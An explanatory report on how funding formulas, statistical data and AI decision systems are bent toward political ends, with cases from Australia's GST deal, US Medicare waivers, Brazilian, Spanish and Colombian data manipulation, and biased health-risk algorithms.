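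Ten days after the interim report, Albanese promised in Perth that "There will be no change to WA's GST arrangements whilst I'm Prime Minister", as The Nightly's *Albanese defies criticism of colleagues, premiers, treasurers and economists* reports. In 2024 he had written a similar promise on a reporter's arm and signed it. His party won nine of the state's 15 federal seats in 2022. The other main party introduced the deal when it was in government, so both parties now have a reason to defend it, and a change of government would probably not end it. On radio, Albanese made a slightly looser promise that "75 cents stays". That would still be true under the commission's minimum option, although Western Australia is now due to get 82 cents.

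On 16 November 2026 the Productivity Commission's *GST distribution reforms* page still listed the final report as being prepared, and at the start of December the Western Australian government's page still described it as forthcoming. The Commission must deliver it by 31 December. The government then has 25 sitting days to table it in parliament, so the public may not see it until well into 2027.

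Even if the deal survives, the dispute may spread to funding that the GST formula does not cover. Albanese said in the same interview that his government would consider the cost of the guarantee when negotiating other funding with the states. Hospital and school agreements have no equivalent of the relativities, so a state would find it difficult to tell whether it had received a worse hospital deal because of its GST compensation. The commission's preferred option has a milder version of the same weakness, since it would let a politician decide which dominant-state effects were costly enough to correct.

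### Waivers for 120 American hospitals

In Australia, the exception was public from the start and its beneficiary was obvious. A provision in America's Medicare Modernization Act of 2003 was less conspicuous. The Act, which added prescription drug coverage to Medicare, survived a crucial vote in the House of Representatives by only 216 to 215. To help win votes, its supporters included Section 508, which let some hospitals apply for higher payments.

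Medicare pays most hospitals a fixed amount for each inpatient case, adjusted by a wage index that measures labour costs in the hospital's area. A hospital could already ask to use a neighbouring area's index if a much better-paid hospital was within 15 miles in a city or 35 miles in the countryside. Section 508 opened another route for hospitals that did not qualify. The law required only that a hospital "meets other criteria, such as quality, as the Secretary may specify". Officials published the criteria about two months after the law passed, when they knew how every member of Congress had voted. One criterion covered urban hospitals in states with fewer than ten people per square mile.

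Cooper, Kowalski and colleagues (2024), in *Politics and Health Care Spending in the United States*, used a freedom of information request to identify the 496 hospitals that applied for a waiver and the 120 that received one. A waiver raised a hospital's payment rates by about 7% on average. The average chance of getting one was 3% among all hospitals, and hospitals whose representative had voted for the law were 1.8 percentage points more likely to get one. That comparison controls for party, seniority and the characteristics of the hospital and area, but the researchers do not claim it is causal. A hospital's managers might, for example, have persuaded their representative to support the law because they hoped for a waiver.

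The evidence of intent is much stronger. Tommy Thompson, the health secretary at the time, told the researchers that benefits like Section 508 were "the only way we were able to do it". He described taking provisions in and out of the bill and asking members whether they could support it with a given provision. Thompson was an interested participant and may have misremembered, but he was admitting to something most politicians would deny. Officials at the Medicare agency separately said they could write rules narrow enough to reach particular hospitals.

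Cooper and colleagues measured the effects by comparing successful applicants with rejected ones before and after 2004. The rejected hospitals are a reasonable comparison because hospitals applied before they knew the detailed criteria, though the rejected ones were more often run for profit. By 2010 Medicare was spending US$5.2 million (11%) more a year on inpatients at the average recipient. Recipients admitted about 7% more patients than otherwise expected. With other comparison groups, the spending increase in 2010 is between US$2.7 million and US$3.4 million, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

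Congress had budgeted US$900 million and scheduled the waivers to end after three years. The recipients formed a Section 508 Coalition, which spent about US$829,000 on lobbying from 2005 to 2007. Congress extended the programme, and it lasted until 2012. By the main estimate, 88 of the hospitals received over US$2.1 billion in extra inpatient payments between 2005 and 2010. In the quarter before the 2008 election, representatives with a recipient hospital in their district raised about US$191,000 more in contributions than they otherwise would have, with a margin of error from roughly US$16,000 to US$366,000. Before the extension, contributions had followed the same path in these districts and the comparison districts, so the hospitals' gratitude is a plausible explanation for the increase.

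A temporary exception can create the lobby that makes it last. Hospitals had no reason to form a Section 508 Coalition before 2004. Western Australia's government likewise now runs a campaign, with a petition and ready-made graphics, to protect its floor and benchmark.

Section 508 was one of many departures from the payment formula. Between 1997 and 2012 Congress passed 16 provisions that raised payments for small groups of hospitals, and by 2012 nearly 30% of hospitals had a reclassification that raised their payments. Politicians could change a hospital's payment by changing which area the formula put it in, even if they could not easily change the formula itself. Earlier research on political favouritism in American spending had assumed that Medicare's formula payments were hard to manipulate.

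### State minimums in COVID-19 relief

A floor can favour some recipients without naming them or inviting applications. Suppose a government gives states US$300 per resident but at least US$1 billion each. A state with ten million people gets US$3 billion, as it would without the floor. A state with one million gets US$1 billion, or US$1,000 per resident, instead of US$300 million. Anyone with a list of state populations can work out which states gain.

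In 2020 and 2021 Congress passed four laws that gave American state and local governments around US$900 billion to deal with the pandemic. Clemens and Veuger (2021), in *Politics and the Distribution of Federal Funds*, tested whether states with more members of Congress per resident received more money per person. Every state has two senators regardless of population, so Montana has about three members of Congress per million people and Arkansas about two. They estimated that each additional member per million residents brought a state about US$670 more per person across the four laws. By that estimate, Montana, with roughly a million residents, received about US$670 million more than it would have with Arkansas's level of representation.

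Most of the advantage came through general relief funds, which Congress distributed by formulas with guaranteed minimums. The advantage appeared in all four laws, though in one it could have been due to chance. Differences in lost tax revenue, unemployment, economic decline or the size of the public sector did not explain it.

The study compares 50 states at one time, so it can't fully separate the effect of representation from other things small states have in common. A floor might exist because every state needs a health department and a legislature, however few people live there. Small states with these fixed costs should have larger public sectors relative to their populations, but the estimate hardly changed when Clemens and Veuger accounted for this. The political explanation is therefore more likely, although the study doesn't show who asked for the floors or what they offered in return.

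After the Democrats won control of the presidency and both chambers, states with entirely Democratic delegations gained about US$300 per person relative to Republican ones. Much of this came from the size of the last package, and some from basing general relief on unemployment instead of population. Education money, which depended on pupil numbers, did not shift this way. Minimum state allocations had favoured small states under both parties.

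The relief also helped incumbent politicians. In *Aid for Incumbents*, Clemens, Payson and Veuger found that incumbents in statewide races from 2020 to 2022 did significantly better where over-representation had brought more relief. Voters in large states had little reason to resent the floors, because their own states were also receiving more than usual. By one forecast, state and local governments would lose US$312 billion in revenue over two years, about a third of what Congress gave them. As in Australia, the people who designed the exception avoided a dispute by adding money.

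### Telling a correction from a concession

Some exceptions make a formula fairer. If the wage index places a hospital in a low-wage area but the hospital competes for nurses with a high-wage area next door, reclassifying it into that area corrects a mistake. A powerful recipient's request is not enough reason to condemn a change, because recipients are often the first to notice an error.

A genuine correction should be possible to describe without mentioning who benefits, and it should apply to everyone affected by the same error. Its size should also depend on the size of the error. Western Australia's proposed 25% discount on assessed mining revenue comes fairly close, because it would apply to mining in any state and directly reduce the penalty for raising royalties. The benchmark is much cruder. It removes the penalty for Western Australia by protecting the state's whole financial advantage,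 whatever its source, and it would do nothing for a poorer state that dominated some other mineral. But Western Australia asked for the discount in addition to the 2018 changes. If the aim were only to correct the treatment of mining, accepting the discount should reduce the need for the floor.

The hospitals that benefited from Section 508 did not match its stated purpose. Thompson described it as a way to get rural hospitals a better deal, which would suggest small hospitals with low wage indexes, but the recipients were larger than the average American hospital and already had a higher index. Some may still have had a fair claim, since one criterion required a hospital to show that its wages were at least 108% of those in the area whose index it wanted. But officials who only wanted to correct the index could have published that criterion before the vote and applied it to everyone permanently.

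Timing and cost can also help identify a concession, which usually appears when someone's consent is needed and is often paid for by outsiders. Neither is conclusive, because governments also correct real errors under pressure, and compensating the losers can be decent.

Buying consent can also be worth the price. The Medicare law gave older Americans drug coverage for the first time and was expected to cost about US$400 billion over ten years. Section 508's budget was US$900 million, about 0.2% of that cost. Mathias Cormann, Australia's finance minister when the GST changes passed, makes a related argument in *Unwinding the 2018 GST reforms would take Australia backwards*. He regards the floor, the benchmark and the guarantee as one system and points out that Western Australia still contributes more to equalisation than any other state ever has. A state that felt cheated might have campaigned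 against equalisation altogether. But an exception bought for one vote or one election can go on costing money for years. Australia's costs A$6.6 billion for 2026–27 alone, more than the government expected it to cost in its first six years.

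## Can the data that feed a rule be manipulated?

Australia's parliament had to pass a law to raise Western Australia's share, and American officials had to publish new criteria to help their chosen hospitals. Someone who changes the data can get a similar result without changing the formula. Researchers have found signs of this in Brazil, Spain and Colombia, mostly by examining figures near a threshold.

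### Brazil's population estimates

Brazil's revenue-sharing fund for municipalities provides about half the income of small and medium-sized ones. The military government that took power in 1964 based the fund on population, partly to stop the traditional political elite from using public money for patronage. Each municipality has a coefficient that rises with population across 18 brackets. It is 0.6 for up to 10,188 inhabitants and 0.8 for 10,189 to 13,584. A municipality's share of its state's money is its coefficient divided by the sum of all the coefficients in the state.

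Suppose a state has ten municipalities, each with a coefficient of 0.6, so each gets 10% of the money. If one extra resident moves a municipality up to 0.8, its share rises to 0.8 / 6.2 = 12.9%, which increases its grant by 29%, and the others fall to 9.7% each.

Between censuses, the national statistical agency, IBGE, estimates how many people live in each municipality. It usually projects the national population and divides it among states and then municipalities, using past census figures. This calculation does not use the thresholds, so about as many municipalities should have estimates just below 10,189 as just above it.

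Litschig (2012), in *Are Rules-based Government Programs Shielded from Special-Interest Politics?*, tested whether Brazil's official population estimates were manipulated around the thresholds that set each municipality's share of a federal fund. The distribution of the 1989 estimates was smooth across the thresholds, as was that of the 1991 census. The 1991 estimates, however, had gaps just below the thresholds and tall spikes just above them. IBGE, the national statistics agency, had given each of 1,870 municipalities, 42% of those in the fund, one of only 18 population figures, such as 10,298 or 13,730. The 1990 estimates were slightly irregular too, but much less than those for 1991.

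A method that ignores the thresholds could hardly produce such a pattern, so somebody must have adjusted the figures with the brackets in mind. The evidence counts against two innocent explanations. One is that officials rounded up the places that narrowly missed a threshold because those places were likely to appeal. That would explain the gaps, but too few municipalities were missing from below the thresholds to account for all the extra ones above. The other is that officials had better information, such as local birth records. In that case their changes should have brought the estimates closer to the census, but the changes moved them further away. Among the municipalities with one of the 18 figures, the 1989 estimates would have put 31% in too high a bracket, and the 1991 estimates put 80% there.

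Litschig then looked at which municipalities benefited. The president at the time, Fernando Collor, was a conservative whom right-wing parties supported in Congress. A municipality had about a 32% chance of being placed in too high a bracket where those parties had won almost no votes in the 1990 congressional election, about 48% where the vote was evenly split, and 40% where they had won nearly all of it. This pattern fits the targeting of swing voters, and it remained after Litschig controlled for population, income, schooling and other local characteristics.

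This is good evidence that politics influenced the estimates, but it was only part of the explanation, because nearly a third of opposition municipalities also ended up in too high a bracket. Litschig can't rule out that some municipalities paid bribes or had friends among federal politicians. IBGE had the final say over the figures, and the study does not identify anyone who told it to change them.

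The estimates for 1985, the last under military rule, show no such pattern once the analysis controls for population. Litschig concludes that the military government followed its own rule and that politicians began to manipulate it after the return to democracy. Two years are weak evidence for this, especially since he lacked the electoral data to test the years in between. The data may have been just as easy to alter in 1985, but the government depended less on elections and so had less to gain from swing voters.

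### How one year's estimates lasted

The 1991 figures should have affected only one year's grants. But the census results weren't ready by the end of that year, so the coefficients stayed almost the same in 1992. When the census figures came out in 1993, most municipalities stood to lose money, because the law required the thresholds to rise with the national population. Congress responded by freezing both the thresholds and the coefficients. This let municipalities that the estimates had undercounted move up without forcing overcounted ones to move down.

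In 1997 Congress decided to phase out the excess by 20 percentage points a year, starting in 1999. A municipality with a coefficient of 0.8 that should have had 0.6 would drop to 0.76 in the first year. A 2001 law postponed the full correction until 2008. Over the 1990s, municipalities that the 1991 estimates had put above a threshold received about US$3.6 million extra on average. For small municipalities, this was about 15% of the annual budget.

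Most municipalities would have lost from the higher thresholds, which gave Congress a reason to freeze the coefficients regardless of the false estimates. But the freeze made a favour in one year's data as valuable as a favour in a lasting rule, without any contest over the rule itself. Officials who adjusted the estimates in 1990 could not easily have foreseen the freeze, so the gain over the decade is a poor guide to their aims.

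### Spain's ghost residents

Until 1997, Spain's central government divided its main grant to municipalities using national population counts. In 1998 it switched to the population registers, which are more up to date but which the municipalities themselves maintain, with checks by the national statistics office, INE. A municipality with more than 5,000 residents gets a weight of 1.17 instead of 1 for every resident. In 2005 this raised the grant from €96 to €113 a head, so registering a 5,001st resident brought a municipality about €85,000 more a year.

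Foremny, Jofre-Monseny and Solé-Ollé (2015), in *‘Hold That Ghost’*, found too many municipalities just above 5,000 people on the registers and too few just below. They fitted a smooth curve to the sizes of municipalities further from the threshold and estimated that about 10% of the municipalities that belonged between 3,850 and 5,000 had crossed the threshold. The average exaggeration across that whole range was only 62 people, but the most extreme municipalities added more than 1,000. Census figures show no break at 5,000, which suggests that attracting real newcomers does not explain the pattern.

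Many town halls could exaggerate their population without forging anything. They could keep immigrants who had gone home on the register, or encourage the owners of holiday homes to sign up. The mayor of Cardona, near Barcelona, wrote to residents asking them to help enlarge the register so the town would not lose money. INE found a more serious problem in Santa Cruz de Tenerife, with nearly 15,000 ghost residents, about 7% of the city's population, and evidence of false identity documents. The mayor of Las Palmas, a rival city in the Canary Islands, estimated that Las Palmas had lost about €6.5 million as a result.

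Foremny and colleagues put the national cost at around €40 million a year, or 1.4% of the grants. The figure is rough because they extrapolated it from municipalities near one threshold, but the problem seems to have been much smaller than in Brazil. Better checks also reduced it. After the 2001 census, INE made town halls explain or correct discrepancies, and from 2005 immigrants from outside the European Union had to renew their registration every two years. The excess above 5,000 fell from 155 cases in 1998–2005 to 35 in 2006–2011, when the break was no longer statistically detectable.

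To identify municipalities that exaggerated their populations, the researchers looked for those with more than 5,000 residents on the register but fewer than 5,000 in the 2001 census. These places tended to have more foreign residents, lower election turnout and mayors who had won comfortably. High debts and taxes made no difference, which suggests that opportunity mattered more than financial need. Municipalities run by the party that governed nationally also seemed more likely to exaggerate. The central government could favour its allies by checking their figures less carefully, without altering any data itself.

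### Colombia's poverty score

Colombia scored families from 0 (poorest) to 100 to decide who could receive subsidised health insurance and, later, other benefits. In towns and cities, a family needed a score of 47 or less. The central government wrote the questionnaire and the program that calculated the scores, but municipalities chose when to hold the interviews and entered the answers.

Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, examined records covering about 18 million urban residents from 1994 to 2003. At first, interviews became much more common before mayoral elections. Many people believed that an interview was enough to qualify them, so local politicians could win goodwill just by sending interviewers. Sometime after July 1997, the government gave municipal officials a pamphlet explaining how to calculate the score. From 1998, far more families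 scored just below the cutoff of 47 than just above it, and the gap grew over time.

When Camacho and Conover recalculated the scores from the recorded answers, most matched the scores on file, so people had usually altered the answers rather than the scores. In one municipality, about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods had interviews dated the same day and received a score of 31. Their recorded schooling, earnings and possessions were identical, and the same supervisor, coordinator and data-entry worker had handled all the interviews. Families could hardly have coordinated this on their own. Across the country, about 415,000 people had suspiciously similar answers, and 97% of them scored below the threshold, compared with about half of the people in a 1993 national survey.

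The researchers also tested innocent explanations. The scoring method can turn about 16 billion combinations of answers into a score, and these combinations do not bunch at 47. A recession in 1999 made many families poorer, but a separate household survey in 2003 showed no break at 47. Municipalities did not shift their interviews towards poorer neighbourhoods enough to explain the break. Camacho and Conover estimate that about three million people had their scores changed, at a cost of about 7% of the health and social security budget.

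The break was larger where mayoral elections were close, but only in the six months before an election. In Spain, by contrast, mayors with safe majorities exaggerated more. The difference probably comes from what voters received. A false poverty score in Colombia gave a family health insurance, and the family might give its vote in return, whereas a false resident in Spain brought money to the town hall and a risk of scandal for the mayor. Colombian mayors couldn't serve consecutive terms, but the votes could still help their party, or help them if they ran for another office later.

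Some of the families who benefited may have been poor despite scoring above 47, so the money may not all have been wasted. Camacho and Conover could not tell how many were poor. But a family in the same position in a municipality with honest officials got nothing.

| | Who controlled the data | Who gained | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil, 1991 | National statistical agency | Municipalities moved up a bracket, and probably a government courting swing voters | Other municipalities in the same state |
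| Spain, mostly 1998–2005 | Town halls | The same town halls | Other municipalities |
| Colombia, 1998–2003 | Municipal offices | Families moved below 47, and local politicians seeking votes | The social budget, and perhaps poorer families |

Only the Brazilian case suggests that a national government used data to favour particular places. In Spain, town halls mostly used data to benefit themselves. In Colombia, the contest over individual favours never really moved to how the rule was written, because local officials could still decide a family's case through the data they entered.

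### What thresholds reveal and what they hide

A funding threshold gives towns a reason to exaggerate their population slightly, but it also makes the exaggeration easier to detect. If Spain had paid a flat €100 per resident, every town hall would have gained from each invented resident, whatever its size. Exaggeration would then have been spread across all municipalities, leaving no break in the population figures for a researcher to find. Foremny and colleagues point out that manipulation is very hard to measure under such a scheme. Replacing steps with a smooth formula would weaken the temptation for towns close to a threshold, but it would also remove the best test for cheating, so the absence of a break in the figures does not prove that towns reported honestly.

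If a rule has no threshold, a researcher needs an independent measurement, such as a census, to check the data for manipulation. A gap between what a formula should pay and what recipients get is weaker evidence. In *National or political cake?*, Maystadt and Salihu calculate that Nigeria's South South region, the home of President Goodluck Jonathan, received 19% of certain transfers when the formula implied 16%. Presidential appointees help to revise the data behind the formula, so manipulation is possible. But Maystadt and Salihu acknowledge that the gap is not hard evidence of manipulation, because they had to reconstruct what the formula would have paid.

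### When people respond to a predictive model

Like officials, the people a rule assesses can have a reason to change the data. They may change their behaviour or their answers once they know what the rule rewards. In Indonesia, adding a question about flat-screen televisions to a census led people to under-report owning one by 16% in a later survey. A trained predictor is especially vulnerable because it relies on patterns from a time when nobody had a reason to fake them.

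Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, tested a remedy with 1,557 people in Kenya, where lenders use phone records to decide who gets a loan. The researchers built an app that recorded how people used their phones, and offered them up to 1,000 shillings a week if it classified them as, for example, high earners.

Their theory starts with one person and one behaviour, such as the number of calls made in a week. Let *x*₀ be the person's usual number, β the reward for each extra call, α the difficulty of changing the behaviour and γ the person's skill at gaming the system. If moving away from *x*₀ costs α(*x* − *x*₀)²/2γ, the person does best by choosing

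*x* = *x*₀ + γβ/α.

People change a behaviour more when the change earns a larger reward and is easier to make. If everyone were equally skilled at manipulation, they would all shift by the same amount, and the predictor could still tell them apart. Differences in skill make the predictor less accurate, because a good manipulator looks like a high earner. In the experiment, people at the 90th percentile of skill found manipulation 2.5 times as easy as those at the 10th.

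To measure α, the researchers paid randomly chosen participants to change one behaviour at a time. Outgoing texts were about 17 times easier to change than outgoing calls. A standard predictor of income added 0.625 cents to a person's payment for each call and subtracted 0.395 cents for each text. With the measured values of α, the formula implies that someone with γ = 1 would make about one more call and send 11 fewer texts a week. The weights in the researchers' "strategy-robust" predictor account for this response. The penalty for each text falls to 0.107 cents, which should reduce the change to about three fewer texts a week, while the weight on calls barely changes.

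The table shows the typical error of each predictor in US dollars, averaged over predictions of income, intelligence and phone activity.

| | Standard predictor | Robust predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary phone use, no rewards | 3.70 | 3.75 |
| Rewards offered, weights hidden | 4.00 | 3.80 |
| Rewards offered, weights shown | 4.93 | 4.31 |

The robust predictor was slightly less accurate on ordinary phone use because it gave less weight to informative but easily faked behaviour. It was more accurate once people had a reason to manipulate. Showing participants the weights raised the standard predictor's error by 23%. When the robust predictor's weights were shown, its error was only 8% higher than that of the standard predictor with hidden weights. Colombia relied on secrecy when it replaced its poverty score, but these results suggest that a government might not need to.

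These percentages are uncertain because each predictor with visible weights was tried for only 200 to 250 person-weeks and participants' responses were noisy. Phone use also explained only about 2% of the variation in income to begin with. The experiment is better evidence that the trade-off exists than of its size in a real welfare programme.

Retraining the predictor on new data can fail badly as a defence against manipulation. Björkegren and colleagues simulated a case in which the most informative behaviour was also the easiest to fake. Retraining on all past data took about a thousand rounds to come close to the robust predictor's accuracy. When they retrained on the latest round alone, the weights swung back and forth indefinitely, because people stopped faking a behaviour once it lost its reward, and retraining then restored its weight. They chose this example to show how retraining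 can go wrong, so retraining would often work better than it did here.

When individuals game a predictor, the money goes to those who are good at it, which is unfair but isn't political capture. It could become capture if a party or a town hall coached its supporters, as Colombian officials did when they supplied suitable answers. The choice of which data to trust can also be political. Giving less weight to an easily faked criterion hurts the honest people who would have qualified under it, and a group that would gain from the change could exaggerate the risk of fraud to bring it about.

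A language model that scores written applications may be even more open to manipulation, because wording is very easy to change. In the formula above, α is close to zero for an applicant who can ask another language model to rewrite a letter in whatever style earns high scores. If all applicants did this equally well, their ranking might not change much, but those with better tools or inside knowledge of the instructions would move ahead. An agency could measure the problem before using such a system by submitting the same facts in several wordings. If the scores varied widely, they would depend partly on something applicants could change without being any poorer or more deserving.

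## Where are the political choices inside an AI decision system?

Officials in Spain and Colombia manipulated data to get round rules that someone else had written. Developers of a trained predictor make choices before it handles its first case, and each choice can change who benefits. They decide what to predict, which past cases to use, how serious each kind of mistake is, and how far results may differ between groups. Someone then sets a threshold and decides what happens to the people on either side of it.

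A public body that buys an AI decision system may control only how the system's output is used. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes this arrangement at colleges that buy software to predict which students will drop out. The vendor chooses the outcome to predict, the training data and what the software optimises, and the college can neither see nor change these choices. The college can only adjust the scores it receives and decide which students its advisers contact.

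### What the system predicts

An agency often can't measure what it cares about, so developers look for a measurable stand-in, called the target variable. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, point out that most ethical assessments skip this step and examine only the finished model. The vendor or the agency's own analysts normally choose the target variable, and according to *FairTargetSim* (2024), they often do so without transparency or attention to fairness.

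An American case shows how much this choice can matter. Many health systems offer extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex illnesses, and use commercial software to find those patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found that one widely used product predicted patients' medical costs, not their illness. Health systems spend less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, partly because poverty makes care harder to reach. The software therefore underestimated how ill Black patients were, although its developers had excluded race from the data.

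Obermeyer and colleagues studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their risk scores were above the 97th percentile. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Yet the software predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, care in the following year cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. A developer who checked the predictions only against costs, the software's target, would have found little wrong.

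The researchers then trained three predictors of their own in the same way, changing only the target. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each predictor ranked highest.

| Target variable | Black patients in the group | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
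| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the target nearly doubled the proportion of Black patients in the selected group, while the group's share of costs or illness changed by only a few percentage points. The study's headline figure is a larger rise, from 17.7% to 46.5%, but it comes from a simulation that replaces healthier White patients with sicker Black patients until those at the cut-off are equally ill. A real predictor has to forecast who will be ill, so the table is a better guide to what a developer could achieve.

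Doctors made the final decisions about enrolment, but they corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. The figure would have been 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, and 29.2% if it had chosen the patients with the worst predicted health.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. It then worked with the researchers to test a target that combined health and costs, which reduced the bias by 84%. Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias* reports that New York's regulators told Optum, the company behind the software, to stop using it or provide evidence against the study. Optum's parent company could face fines of up to $1,000 per violation, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *New York investigates UnitedHealth algorithm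 after racial bias claims*. A later study, *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, found that a racial difference among high-risk patients disappeared when predicted chronic conditions replaced predicted costs.

None of this is evidence of political capture. Predicting costs was a reasonable choice for a programme meant partly to save money, and the study contains no evidence that anyone chose it to exclude Black patients. But someone who wanted to steer the programme could have done so just by choosing one defensible prediction target over another.

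### Which past cases it learns from

Developers normally choose the training records, and a vendor might not tell even its customers which ones it used. A new system trained on these records can repeat old favouritism, because they show what officials did, whether or not it was right.

Suppose officials used to approve 80% of sound applications from districts loyal to the government and 50% of equally sound ones from elsewhere. A model trained to predict those approvals will give them scores of about 0.8 and 0.5, provided something in the file, such as a postcode, distinguishes loyal districts from the rest. If the office then approves everything above 0.6, it will accept every sound application from loyal districts and reject every sound one from elsewhere. This turns a partial advantage into a complete one, even if nobody in the office knows about the earlier favouritism.

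Accurate records can also lead to wrong predictions. McConvey and colleagues give the hypothetical example of an international student who is struggling to study in his third language. Earlier international students mostly finished their courses, so the software predicts that he will too, and no adviser contacts him.

Developers also decide which facts from each record the predictor may use. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* revisits the hospital case to examine how that choice affects which patients the software identifies.

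### How serious each mistake is

A benefits office can grant a claim to someone who isn't eligible or deny one to someone who is. If nobody decides which mistake is worse, standard learning methods treat both as equally bad by default, because they try to get as many cases right as possible (Elkan, 2001, *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*).

When officials do choose, they may have their own reputations in mind. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, suggest that officials may worry too much about releasing a defendant who reoffends and too little about detaining people unnecessarily, because the second mistake is harder to see. Similarly, a minister is more likely to face questions about a fraudulent benefit claim than about an eligible family that got nothing. Even without lobbying, the penalties a system assigns to errors can therefore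 become skewed towards avoiding the more visible mistake. Cofone and Strandburg note that the public typically sees a system's outputs but not the judgements behind them.

### How far groups may differ

Legislators and regulators sometimes set these limits in public. *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) describes an American employment guideline under which the acceptance rate for any group should be at least 80% of the rate for the most successful group. Where no such rule applies, the developer or the agency has to decide whether to set a limit and what it should be.

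The choice is difficult because reasonable limits conflict. Suppose 60 of 100 claimants in one region are eligible, and 30 of 100 in another. A perfect system would approve those 90 people and no one else. If the government requires equal approval rates without changing the total, each region gets 45 approvals, so 15 eligible people in the first region are refused and 15 ineligible people in the second are approved. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) describes a similar tension between fairness and the other goals of a decision system.

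Real predictors also make mistakes, which creates another conflict. When groups have different rates of success, no method can achieve equal approval rates, equal error rates and scores that mean the same thing in every group all at once. McConvey and colleagues tried six adjustments on 168,550 student records from a college in Ontario, working under the limits a vendor would impose. The adjustments moved mistakes from one group to another without consistently reducing the disparities. Two of the adjustments favoured groups already ahead, because the researchers' code defined disadvantage by group size.

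Someone also has to decide which groups to compare. A limit on differences between races may protect people from discrimination, while a limit on differences between regions works much like the floor in a grant formula. A politician could present either as a fairness requirement.

### Where the threshold comes from

Let *p* be the chance that a claimant is eligible, *G* the cost of a wrongful grant and *D* the cost of a wrongful denial. Granting the claim has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*G*, and denying it has an expected cost of *pD*. Granting is therefore the better choice when (1 − *p*)*G* < *pD*, which means

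*p* > *G* / (*G* + *D*).

If a wrongful grant and a wrongful denial are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a wrongful grant is four times as bad, the threshold is 4/5, or 80%. Someone with a 70% chance of being eligible would be approved under the first threshold and denied under the second, with no change in the law or the model. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) gives the opposite case, in which leaving a cancer untreated is four times as bad as giving unnecessary chemotherapy. Doctors should then treat anyone whose chance of having cancer is above 20%.

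The calculation also works backwards. A threshold *t* implies that a wrongful grant is *t*/(1 − *t*) times as bad as a wrongful denial, so a minister who insists on 0.95 is treating a wrongful grant as 19 times as bad, a ratio few ministers would want to defend in parliament.

A higher threshold can affect some places much more than others. In this invented example, two districts have equal numbers of eligible people, but one keeps better records, so the predictor can tell that district's claimants apart more easily.

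| | Good records | Poor records |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Eligible claimants | 700 | 700 |
| Scores | 750 people at 0.9, 250 at 0.1 | Everyone at 0.7 |
| Grants at a threshold of 0.5 | 750 | 1,000 |
| Grants at a threshold of 0.8 | 750 | 0 |

The scores are accurate in both districts, since 70% of the people who score 0.7 are eligible. But raising the threshold takes no grants away from the first district and ends all grants in the second, where it prevents 300 wrongful grants and denies money to 700 eligible people. A government whose supporters live in the first district could justify this change by talking only about fraud.

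An agency can usually set the threshold even for a system it has bought, and may be able to change it without telling claimants. Publishing the threshold helps, but it can be misleading if the penalties for wrong decisions are already built into another part of the system. Elkan proved that counting each record of an ineligible claimant four times has, in principle, the same effect as raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8. If developers do this and the agency then applies a published threshold of 0.8, a claimant needs a 94% chance of being eligible (odds of 16 to 1). The effect may be smaller in practice, because some common learning methods respond only weakly to such reweighting. Elkan recommends leaving the records alone and applying the penalties explicitly when making decisions.

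*When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (Pollack, Daillak and colleagues, 2026) does this for kidney transplants. Nearly 30% of the kidneys recovered from deceased donors in the United States in 2023 were never transplanted. Organisations normally offer each kidney to patients in order of priority. Skipping the queue can save a kidney that is hard to place, but it is unfair to the patients near the front. The researchers estimated the probability that a patient would accept the kidney within 100 offers, and treated losing a usable kidney as twice as serious as skipping the queue unnecessarily. The system therefore recommends leaving the queue when that probability is below 2/3.

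In a test on better-quality kidneys, the most accurate model identified 3,300 of the 4,944 that were hard to place. It also recommended skipping the queue for 1,870 of the 13,612 that were not. Treating the two mistakes as equally serious would have lowered the threshold to 1/2 and left more kidneys in the queue. Transplant patients never voted on the ratio used to weigh these mistakes, but they could at least argue for a different one because it is published and adjustable.

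### What happens after the score

Agency managers normally decide how to act on a score, within a budget that politicians set. An agency could use the same predictor of college dropout to offer high-risk students tutoring or to take away their scholarships.

*The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) compares two common ways of sharing out a scarce service. An agency can serve people strictly in order of need until the places run out, or reserve a share of the places for each group. The table gives each person's chance of a place in an invented programme that reserves 50%, 30% and 20% of its places for the three groups.

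| Group | Strict order, 100 places | Shares, 100 places | Strict order, 40 places | Shares, 40 places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High need (80 people) | 100% | 63% | 50% | 25% |
| Medium need (120 people) | 17% | 25% | 0% | 10% |
| Low need (200 people) | 0% | 10% | 0% | 4% |

With fixed shares, someone with high need is 2.5 times as likely to get a place as someone with medium need, whatever the budget. If places are given in strict order of need, the ratio is 6 to 1 with 100 places, and with 40 places the medium group gets nothing. A politician who represents mostly medium-need voters would have good reason to argue for fixed shares, especially before a budget cut. The choice between these rules is usually easier to observe than the earlier choices because it affects who gets the service, but people who get nothing may not find out that the system assessed them.

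### How a language model gets its objective

A language model can rank the same claimants without anyone training a predictor for the task. Suppose a housing office tells a model to rank applications for emergency repairs by need. A scoring guide might weight the criteria by allowing up to 40 points for danger, 30 for ill health and 30 for overcrowding, but the model still has to judge whether a leaking roof deserves 10 points for danger or 30.

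The office may add sample applications with the scores they should get. If every high-scoring sample describes a city flat, the model may give too few points to a farmhouse with a failing roof. That would favour city applicants, even though no one wrote that preference into the guide.

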